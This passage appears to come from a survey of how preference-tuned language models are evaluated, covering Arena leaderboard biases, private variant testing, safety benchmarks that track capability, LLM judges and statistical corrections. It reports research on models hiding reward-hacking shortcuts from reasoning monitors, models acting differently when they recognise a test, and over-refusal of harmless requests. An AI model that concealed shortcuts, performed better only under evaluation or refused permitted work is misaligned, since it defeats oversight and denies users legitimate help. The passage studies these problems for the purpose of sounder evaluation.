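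A later version also corrects for emojis and tone. Arena had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the tone of each model's answers and compared how often each tone won. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers did better than expected, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These figures suggest how training on votes could push a model towards the kind of behaviour that OpenAI had to withdraw. They don't prove that a cheerful tone wins votes by itself, since better models may also be more cheerful.

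### The Llama 4 Maverick submission

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell when Arena corrected for tone and style. Maverick had risen to second place on the leaderboard in early April 2025, which confused users who had tried it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

Meta's entry on the LMArena leaderboard was a different model from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published over 2,000 of the model's contests so people could read the answers. It also added the downloadable version to the site and said it would update its rules.

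The votes may well have measured the experimental model's popularity correctly, but they were not evidence about the released model. It's less clear whether the experimental model was good at anything besides winning votes. Surge AI says the model answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. The company also re-judged 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that casual votes are unreliable. Some disagreement is also normal, and OpenAI's own researchers sometimes disagreed with each other when they compared summaries.

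### Private tests and published scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 private variants over three months, and the researchers saw none from academic laboratories. The study draws on about 2 million contests and 243 models. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

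A company that tests many variants and releases the highest-scoring one benefits partly from luck, as does best-of-$n$ sampling against a reward model. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a 95% margin of error of 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. The highest of 27 normal draws averages about 2 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant's score would be about 20 points too high.

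Singh and colleagues also simulated this, but they report the result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Either way, the size of the gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

They also tested the site by submitting the same 8B model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so this is an ordinary chance difference. Two versions of a 32B model that did well on different benchmarks then scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, which is harder to attribute to chance.

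Arena disputed much of the paper. It replied that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants, subject to capacity. It pointed out that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and that the identical copies' scores agreed within their margins of error. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases.

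Arena's first replies disappointed Willison because they didn't address his main concern. If a company can test dozens of models and the unsuccessful scores stay private, it has a strong incentive to keep trying until one scores well, and the public can't see how many attempts it took.

Arena is right that new votes remove the luck, but they don't remove the effect of choosing a model for its popularity. If 27 variants differ in how much voters like them, the winner will keep its high score however many votes it receives. Private testing helps companies find their best models, as Arena says it does, only to the extent that voters' preferences match what makes a model good. If voters favour long, cheerful answers, private testing will tend to select the variant that writes them, even without training on the votes.

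The paper's other main claim is that data from the site helps companies tailor their models to it. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. Prompts also recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January. To estimate what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model with different shares of Arena data and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

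| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while general knowledge, measured by MMLU, stayed about the same. The paper treats this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. Arena fairly objects that Arena-Hard uses an automatic judge and fixed prompts, so the result doesn't directly measure human votes. MMLU is also a poor test of whether the improvement was real, because chat data is unlikely to teach a model many new facts. Human ratings on prompts from another source would be more informative.

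### How the leaderboard works now

The paper recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. In its reply, Arena instead proposed to label a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct for a lucky score, but companies could still test any number of variants.

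Companies can still test unreleased models under anonymous labels, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. But once testing of a public model has begun, the company can't stop it, and Arena publishes the result. Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, also allows a preliminary score before a model's official release. The company must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If it withdraws access sooner, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. These rules make it harder to advertise a score for a model that the public never gets, as happened with Maverick.

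Arena has also begun to rank models by something other than votes. Its team announced on Product Hunt a leaderboard that ranks AI agents by signals from real sessions, such as whether the task was confirmed as successful and whether the agent recovered from failed commands. Recovery is visible in the session's log, so it depends less on whether the user likes the answer. Confirmed success is less independent of user approval if users do the confirming, because they may accept unfinished work, just as Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted faulty programs.

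## Safety scores that were trained on or that track something else

People can approve of an answer that is false or harmful, so developers also report separate safety scores, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. These scores can improve without the model becoming safer. The model may be refusing more requests of every kind, it may just be more capable, or training may have taught it to hide the behaviour the score measures.

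### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Llama 2's chat model went partway toward this when it refused to explain how to kill a Linux process. Over-refusal tests, such as XSTest and its successors XSB and OR-Bench, measure this problem using harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a low refusal rate is good.

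In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8B chat models to resist attackers who spread a harmful request over several messages. Each model assessed what the user wanted, then wrote "comply" or "refuse" before replying. It earned a reward if that decision was right for the conversation. Half of the training conversations were harmless.

The table gives percentages. "Safe answers" is an average over five sets of attacks, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. In the "classifier reward" version, a harmfulness classifier scored the reply instead of the decision. MTSA is an earlier method based on DPO.

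| Model and training | Safe answers | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, XSB | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1, decision reward | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3, before | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3, decision reward | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3, classifier reward | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3, MTSA | 84.8 | 38.4 | 53.5 | 64.2 |

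A paper that reported only safety and general ability would have shown a large gain in safety with almost no loss of ability. The general benchmarks bypass the chat format, so safety training hardly affects them. Ma and colleagues report "somewhat higher over-refusal", a mild description given that the XSTest rate doubled for Llama and more than tripled for Qwen.

The harmless half of the training data should have discouraged over-refusal, but it came from ordinary chats, which probably include few requests that sound dangerous. A policy could therefore earn full reward on both halves and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Adding more of these chats reduced over-refusal only slightly, which fits that explanation. Greater safety doesn't always bring more over-refusal, though. On Qwen, the classifier reward produced more safe answers than MTSA with less than half as many refusals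 on XSTest.

The safe rate also depends heavily on the attacks. The decision reward raised Llama's rate from 54.5% to 98.8% on AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful requests for training, but only from 38.0% to 58.5% on MHJ, a set of human-written attacks not used in training.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports the same opposition between safety and over-refusal tests in the results of 134 models. The researchers looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain scores on eight safety benchmarks, and settled on three. One is essentially strictness about refusing. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models go along with harmful requests, are at the opposite end of it from the hard version of OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal. TruthfulQA belongs to a different ability, whose correlation with strictness is only 0.01. An average of all eight benchmarks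 would therefore be hard to interpret.

### Judges disagree about what is unsafe

Refusals are fairly easy to count, but someone also has to decide whether a model's answers are safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge GPT-4o mini's answers to about 350 prompts. Most prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The rest concerned violence, crime and similar topics.

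The judges agreed reasonably well about violence. On the advice prompts, Llama 3.3 70B classed 81% of the requests as safe and Gemma 3 27B only 13%, though Gemma put most of the others in a middle category for requests with both good and bad uses. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. GPT-4o mini apparently rated all of its own answers safe. The same model could therefore score 100% or less than 50%, depending on the judge. The study has no human labels for these answers, so it can't show which judge was right.

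Vishnubhotla and colleagues also show that percent agreement, the usual measure of a judge's reliability, can be misleading. Suppose a judge rates 100 answers twice and flags one answer as unsafe each time, but not the same one. Its two sets of ratings agree on 98% of the answers, even though they disagree about which answer is unsafe. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by setting 0 at the agreement expected by chance and 1 at perfect agreement.

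Each judge rated the advice answers in English and in five translations. Command A's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. Haiku's verdicts matched just 80.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.58. Command A looks far more reliable by raw agreement, but Haiku does after the correction.

Writing a precise definition of "unsafe" into the judge's instructions often fails to make the judge apply it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges different safety policies and found that they mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. Explaining recent slang and events that their training was unlikely to cover did help, raising the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. A developer who trains a model against such a judge may therefore be training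 on the boundary the judge learned instead of the definition in the instructions.

Methods can keep the same ranking under different judges even when their safe rates change. Ma and colleagues found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on individual answers, but their method ranked first under all six judges they tried.

### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Some safety scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

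They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. They rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Model $i$'s capability score is that sum:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,B_{ij}$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Ren and colleagues then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, after reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

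| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in overseeing very capable models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Fair decisions about people | 0.33 |
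| GCG attacks | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. By that standard, MT-Bench and TruthfulQA look like further tests of capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability.

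The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, but it also tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident but scores 0.10, because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

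### How much the correlations prove

A correlation between safety scores and capability across models doesn't establish what a particular tuning method changes. SimPO raised Llama 3's TruthfulQA score by nine points but lowered its maths score by 18, so greater capability probably doesn't explain the gain. Comparing models tuned from the same starting point removes much of the confounding by capability.

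Ren and colleagues considered this answer and doubted that people would stick to such a rule. They point to one version of BBQ, a bias test, whose scores have a 0.77 correlation with capability. BBQ's developers present that version as a comparison for the real test, yet Google DeepMind and others have reported it as a safety result. This is a fair criticism of company announcements, but it is weaker against a DPO paper that tunes one model in several ways.

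A benchmark can also track capability and still measure something that matters for safety. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a property will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a post by adamk, Ren and colleagues, presented this argument on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that the paper warns about benchmarks with a high correlation and a high "slope" without defining slope. Slope matters because a rank correlation ignores the size of differences between scores. If the best and worst models are only two points apart, capability can't raise the score by much, even if the correlation is high.

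The sample also has only 26 models, many of them closely related. At that size, a standard 95% confidence interval for Chatbot Arena's correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

Ren and colleagues consider benchmarks that correlate negatively with general capabilities fairly safe from safetywashing, but a model can score better on these benchmarks by becoming less capable. WMDP, for example, asks multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model that guessed at random would look very safe. Training that damaged a model's knowledge of biology in general would also improve its score.

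*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) asks the same question about newer benchmarks for AI agents. In a small group of models, R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise risky behaviour, and AgentHarm, which tests whether it refuses harmful tasks, had seemed to rank models in opposite orders. That pattern disappeared with 18 models. Scores on part of R-Judge and on a test of resistance to hidden instructions tended to rise with capability, while AgentHarm scores tended to fall. But the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and a standard comparison with random data gave no support for any common factor, so the researchers do not infer that the benchmarks share an underlying "safety" factor. The lack of evidence for one is another reason to distrust an average of the benchmarks' scores.

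### Training on written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour, such as taking shortcuts. For example, a model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Counting the shortcuts a model mentions can work quite well as a measure of safety until developers use those mentions in training.

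Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the results don't describe Argon.

During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone using those terms to track shortcuts would have seen a big improvement. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

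If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned at all in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. The fall in hacking terms was therefore much larger than any fall in openly mentioned shortcuts, probably because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

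As long as training doesn't act on a model's reasoning, nothing discourages the model from writing about a shortcut, so the reasoning is useful evidence of what it is doing. Once training penalises mentions of the shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by solving the task properly or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, which also keeps any reward the shortcut earns. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the mention is a result of the shortcut and suppressing it doesn't stop the model from using the shortcut.

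Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run. But two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-scale model.

Some researchers still see a case for training on the reasoning. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves open that supervising each step of the reasoning could be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor. That would be a reasonable trade-off if the model behaved better as a result. In Google's run the behaviour seems to have got worse too, though carefully designed supervision might do better. Either way, the developer would need a measure of shortcuts that doesn't rely on the reasoning, such as checks on the solutions.

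### Models that recognise a test

A safety score may also fail to carry over to ordinary use if the model recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from the institute's own tests that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that leading models have also become more aware of being tested as their general abilities have grown. This awareness sometimes appears to change what a model does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the model took shortcuts 7% of the time instead of 34%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose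 rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one task. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but cheema objects that the company gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, the behaviour changed. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to discount a good score. Bad results are easier to interpret, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat them as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

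## What a paper should report

Many of the failures described so far would have been easy to spot if the papers had reported a few more numbers. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies two concepts from educational testing to language models, reliability and validity, which help to decide which numbers to report. A metric is reliable if random error barely affects it, so that repeating the measurement gives nearly the same score. It is valid if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. ROUGE always gives the same summary the same score, but it was not a valid measure of quality on the Reddit summaries. Testing on more prompts reduces random error but does not correct a judge's preference for long answers.

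### Describing the training

A paper should state in a few sentences what the training signal is, where its labels came from, and how that source is related to each reported metric. With such a statement beside the AutoRank score of the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT, readers would have known that three of the five metrics were closely related to its reward. The main objection is that developers don't always know this about an open model they use as a teacher, but reporting "unknown" is still useful. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for documenting a judge, including its version, its prompts and whether it was used for data labelling, training or evaluation. None directly covers whether the judge is related to the source of the training labels, so papers on preference tuning would need to add that question.

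The results should include the training signal next to the score from a held-out judge, or from a panel of judges from several companies. If the training signal keeps rising while the held-out score stalls, the policy is probably overoptimised, as happened when GPT-4o mini supplied the reward for medical answers. This comparison only requires scoring the saved answers again, but it can miss a failure because a held-out judge can make the same mistakes as the training judge.

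A paper should report both scores for the whole training run and explain how the authors chose the checkpoint they report. Reporting only the best checkpoint, as RewardBench 2's tuning experiment does, can hide a later collapse. Scoring ten checkpoints takes ten times as much compute as scoring one, but a few hundred prompts are enough for a rough curve. Since users receive only one checkpoint, it is fair to leave out the others if the authors chose it without looking at the test results. Otherwise the reported score includes some luck.

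A paper should also report how many settings it tried for its own method and how many for the baselines, because tuning can change which method performs better. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, studied algorithms that learn to control robots and play games from recorded data. With the published settings, an algorithm called BCQ outperformed one called IQL, but the order reversed after they tuned each algorithm's settings thoroughly.

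Average answer length and KL divergence from the starting model take very little effort to report. In the rubric experiments, the medical model's answers nearly tripled in length, an early hint that it was scoring higher by including more content. Neither number measures quality directly, since longer answers can be better and a policy can in theory exploit a reward model with almost no KL divergence. Measuring KL on prompts unlike the training prompts would also help, because InstructGPT lost skills that its training prompts seldom required.

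### Testing what the paper claims

If an abstract claims better reasoning or accuracy, the paper needs to report at least one ground-truth benchmark for that quality. SimPO scored higher on AlpacaEval but much lower on school maths, so the judge's score alone would have supported a false claim about reasoning. Such tests usually take few resources to run. The objection is that tone and helpfulness have no answer key, and that a benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to. Where no good test exists, authors can narrow the claim to "judges prefer these answers".

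Papers should also publish the metrics that fell, preferably in the main text. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, but the SimPO paper left its falls in maths scores to an appendix. Full reporting mostly risks the authors' reputation, since a complete table looks worse than a rival's selective one. It also raises a statistical problem, because if a paper reports twenty benchmarks, one of them may well show a "significant" fall by chance. Authors can largely address this by naming the benchmarks before training and giving uncertainty intervals for all of them.

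People should rate a random sample of the answers. Their ratings would have revealed CommandA-WMT's failure in Egyptian Arabic, which its automatic scores did not show. This rule is the most expensive to follow, and the best objection to it is that people also miss errors, as the readers who had three minutes per answer did. Papers should therefore report who the raters were, how long they had and how often they agreed.

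Average agreement can hide low agreement on some types of prompt. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research norms, had three people label 1,000 responses. They agreed unanimously on 88.3%, but agreement was lowest on the type of prompt the paper calls covert. A judging pipeline that combines several decisions also needs a check on its final output, because each step can be mostly right while the combination is wrong. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had its raters check the final labels behind its headline numbers for this reason.

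Readers can also easily misread a result in which a judge agrees with people more than those people agree with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports such a result and says the likely reason is that the study compared the judge with the average of three people's scores, which is less noisy than any one person's.

A paper needs to report uncertainty across both prompts and training seeds. *ActReview* (2026), which trains a model to write peer reviews, resamples its test cases to get intervals and treats differences below two points as trends. That is sensible, but resampling test cases can't show whether another training run would have given the same result. In Fetanat's code experiments, two runs that differed only in their seed could show quite different gains.

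*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) trains with five seeds per condition. The seed changes the initial values of the trained weights and the order of the data, but all five runs share one generated dataset, so the intervals don't include variation from generating the data. The study took about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards. Training a large model five times can cost far more, and many academic groups can't afford it. They could repeat the experiment on a smaller model and say that the main result comes from one run.

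### Are the errors unrelated?

Authors who know about metric interference often report a different metric from the one they trained on. That isn't enough, because different metrics can share errors, as COMET and BLEURT do. Judges from different companies can share errors too.

Authors can estimate how far two metrics share errors if people have rated some of the same answers. Let $a$ be the training signal, $b$ the reported metric and $h$ the human rating. After computing the three correlations across individual answers, they can estimate the correlation between the errors as

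$$r_{ab\cdot h} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ah}\,r_{bh}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ah}^2)(1-r_{bh}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{ah}\,r_{bh}$ is the correlation that $a$ and $b$ would have if they shared only what people also see. In the best-of-16 example, the proxy and both metrics each had a correlation of 0.71 with true quality, so the product is about 0.50 for either metric. The independent metric had a correlation of 0.50 with the proxy, which gives (0.50 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0. The related metric had a correlation of 0.875 with the proxy, which gives 0.375/0.50 = 0.75, the value built into the example.

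Noisy human ratings make the metrics' errors look more correlated than they are. If two people's ratings of the same answers correlate at only 0.5, a metric that would correlate at 0.71 with noise-free ratings correlates at 0.50 with one person's ratings. For two such metrics with independent errors, the formula then gives 0.33 instead of 0. Dividing $r_{ah}$ and $r_{bh}$ by the square root of the correlation between raters brings the estimate back to 0. This correction assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so if all the raters like cheerful answers, the method counts cheerfulness as quality.

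With 200 rated answers and little rater noise, the margin of error around an estimate of zero is about 0.14. That is enough to rule out metrics that share most of their errors, but not to show that the overlap is negligible.

The rated answers must include some from the tuned model, because a judge's errors can change with the model it judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured judges with Youden's $J$, which is the share of right answers a judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0 on average. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 when judging Gemma 3's.

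Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. A correction based on human labels for each model's own answers correctly put Gemma ahead, but exaggerated its lead to about 15 points. Preference tuning changes how a model writes, so a paper that validates its judge only on the starting model's answers risks the same kind of error.

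A paper can also check its judges without human ratings by comparing several judges' scores on several qualities. Xiao and colleagues recommend doing this with a table of correlations that psychologists have used since 1959. Two judges' ratings of coherence should correlate more strongly than one judge's ratings of coherence and relevance. If they don't, each judge is probably giving one overall rating under different names, as the judges who rated "style" on Arena-Hard seem to have done. This check can't detect a mistake that all the judges make.

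### Getting more from a few human ratings

A judge's raw score can mislead even when its errors have nothing to do with training. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time then scores 60%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 66%, so a gain of 10 points looks like 6. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this with a formula from medical screening:

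$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's raw score, $q_1$ is the share of right answers it accepts, and $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The second model's corrected score is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60, which is the correct value. Authors estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from answers that people have also marked, and the interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates.

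Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. This case is favourable because the raw score of 30% corrects to an accuracy of zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. With the same judge and a raw score of 50%, by their formula, the same precision takes nearly 900 labels if they are split evenly between right and wrong answers, or about 700 with the best split.

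In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) shows that a carefully validated judge can still produce a false finding. Six judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score had what researchers call substantial agreement with human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66). A standard test found a significant difference between topics in the judges' scores (p = 0.0002) but not in the human scores (p = 0.47). The judges had scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low.

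Better agreement doesn't necessarily prevent false findings. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, they were most common where agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a range usually called almost perfect. This is probably because a small, constant bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random noise.

The remedy Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference. People rate a random sample of the answers, and the judge scores everything. The corrected estimate is the human average on the sample, plus a weight $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's average on everything and its average on the sample. The judge then only adjusts for the sample being easier or harder than the full set. With 30 human ratings per topic, this gave p = 0.31 for the essays. How much the judge adds depends on its correlation $\rho$ with people:

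$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers people rated, $N$ is the number the judge scored, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of human ratings that would be as informative without the judge. Arawjo advises aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2.

Those thresholds are hard to meet for preferences. When each side wins about half the time, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 requires the judge to agree with people on about 82% of pairs, and a $\rho^2$ of 0.2 requires about 72%. AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority on 65%, which gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.09. A judge like that saves hardly any human ratings on everyday chat. Judges should save more where answers are clearly right or wrong.

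Choosing carefully which answers people rate can also reduce the number of ratings needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge agrees with people. It draws 20 random subsets of the answers and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People then rate only that subset. On average, this reduced the estimation error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and it needed 32.5% fewer ratings. The method assumes that other models disagree with the judge in similar ways to people. Prediction-powered inference requires a simple random sample, which this subset isn't, so a team should be wary of using the same ratings for both methods.

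A judge that usually agrees with people may still rank methods wrongly. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared seven ways of measuring a model's confidence in its answers. In one setting, the method that came first with human verdicts had an average rank of 2.3 with good judges and 4.4 with bad ones. They found that a judge's accuracy only roughly predicts how much it distorts the ranking. Gehrmann's advice to check separately whether a metric ranks systems and individual answers correctly applies here too.

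### A filled-in example

The model, the judges and all the numbers in this table are invented. Wren is a chat model whose developers tuned it to give clearer and more accurate advice on tenancy law. They report the checkpoint from step 400 of their first training run.

| Line | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal (reward model trained on Judge A's choices) | 0.2 | 1.9 |
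| Win rate against the starting model, Judge A | – | 74% |
| Win rate, Judge B (another company, 2,000 prompts) | – | 62% |
| Win rate, people (200 of those prompts, chosen at random) | – | 55% |
| Win rate, Judge B, on the same 200 prompts | – | 64% |
| Agreement between two people | – | 74% |
| Agreement between Judge B and the human majority | – | 70% |
| Tenancy law exam, 500 questions | 63.0 | 62.4 |
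| School maths, 1,000 problems | 71.5 | 64.0 |
| Average answer length, in words | 180 | 310 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 21 |
| Training signal at steps 200, 400, 600 and 800 | – | 1.2, 1.9, 2.3, 2.6 |
| Win rate at those steps, Judge B, 300 other prompts | – | 57%, 63%, 60%, 52% |
| Win rate in three training runs, Judge B | – | 62%, 58%, 66% |

The rise in the training signal shows only that training raised the reward. Judge A's 74% is a case of metric interference, because the reward model was trained on Judge A's choices. The figure from Judge B, which was not used in that training, is 62%, so relying on Judge A would have doubled the apparent lead over 50%, from 12 points to 24.

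People preferred Wren's answer on 55% of the prompts they rated, with a 95% interval from 48% to 62%, so they may have no preference. Judge B's win rate for Wren on the same prompts was 64%, about 9 points too high. The best weight for the correction is about 0.4, which gives a corrected win rate of 55 + 0.4 × (62 − 64), or about 54%. Two people agreed on 74% of pairs, so much of the disagreement with Judge B may reflect ordinary differences in taste. But Judge B's 70% agreement with the majority corresponds to a $\rho^2$ of only 0.15, so its verdicts on the other 1,800 prompts add about as much information as 32 more human ratings.

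The exam score fell by three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance, so the developers have no evidence for calling the model "more accurate". The model also solved 75 fewer maths problems. That drop is too large to be explained by the choice of problems, though it comes from a single run.

Wren's answers became 72% longer, so readers should also ask for a length-corrected win rate. The KL figure is hard to interpret on its own. OpenAI's final Reddit summarizers had similar KL values, but KL is summed over every word and their summaries were far shorter, so Wren has diverged less per word from its reference model.

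The training signal kept rising until step 800, while Judge B's win rate fell to 52%. Training past step 400 was therefore overoptimisation, at least as measured by Judge B. The developers chose the step 400 checkpoint because it had the highest win rate under Judge B. This gave Judge B a small role in development and may slightly inflate the 62% win rate. That figure is the average of three runs, and with so few runs the 95% interval is wide, from 52% to 72%.

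An abstract based on this table could report that an outside judge prefers Wren's longer answers, but not that Wren knows more law. It should also mention the maths.

### What conferences ask for and what papers disclose

Several of these rules already exist in some form. On the checklist for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors state whether their paper reports error bars or significance tests for its main claims. They should also say which source of variation the error bars capture and how they calculated them. Under the instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a paper that omits the checklist faces rejection without review. But authors may answer "No" if they have a good reason, and the instructions list the excessive computation needed for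 error bars as an example. A paper on preference tuning can therefore comply even if it reports only one training run.

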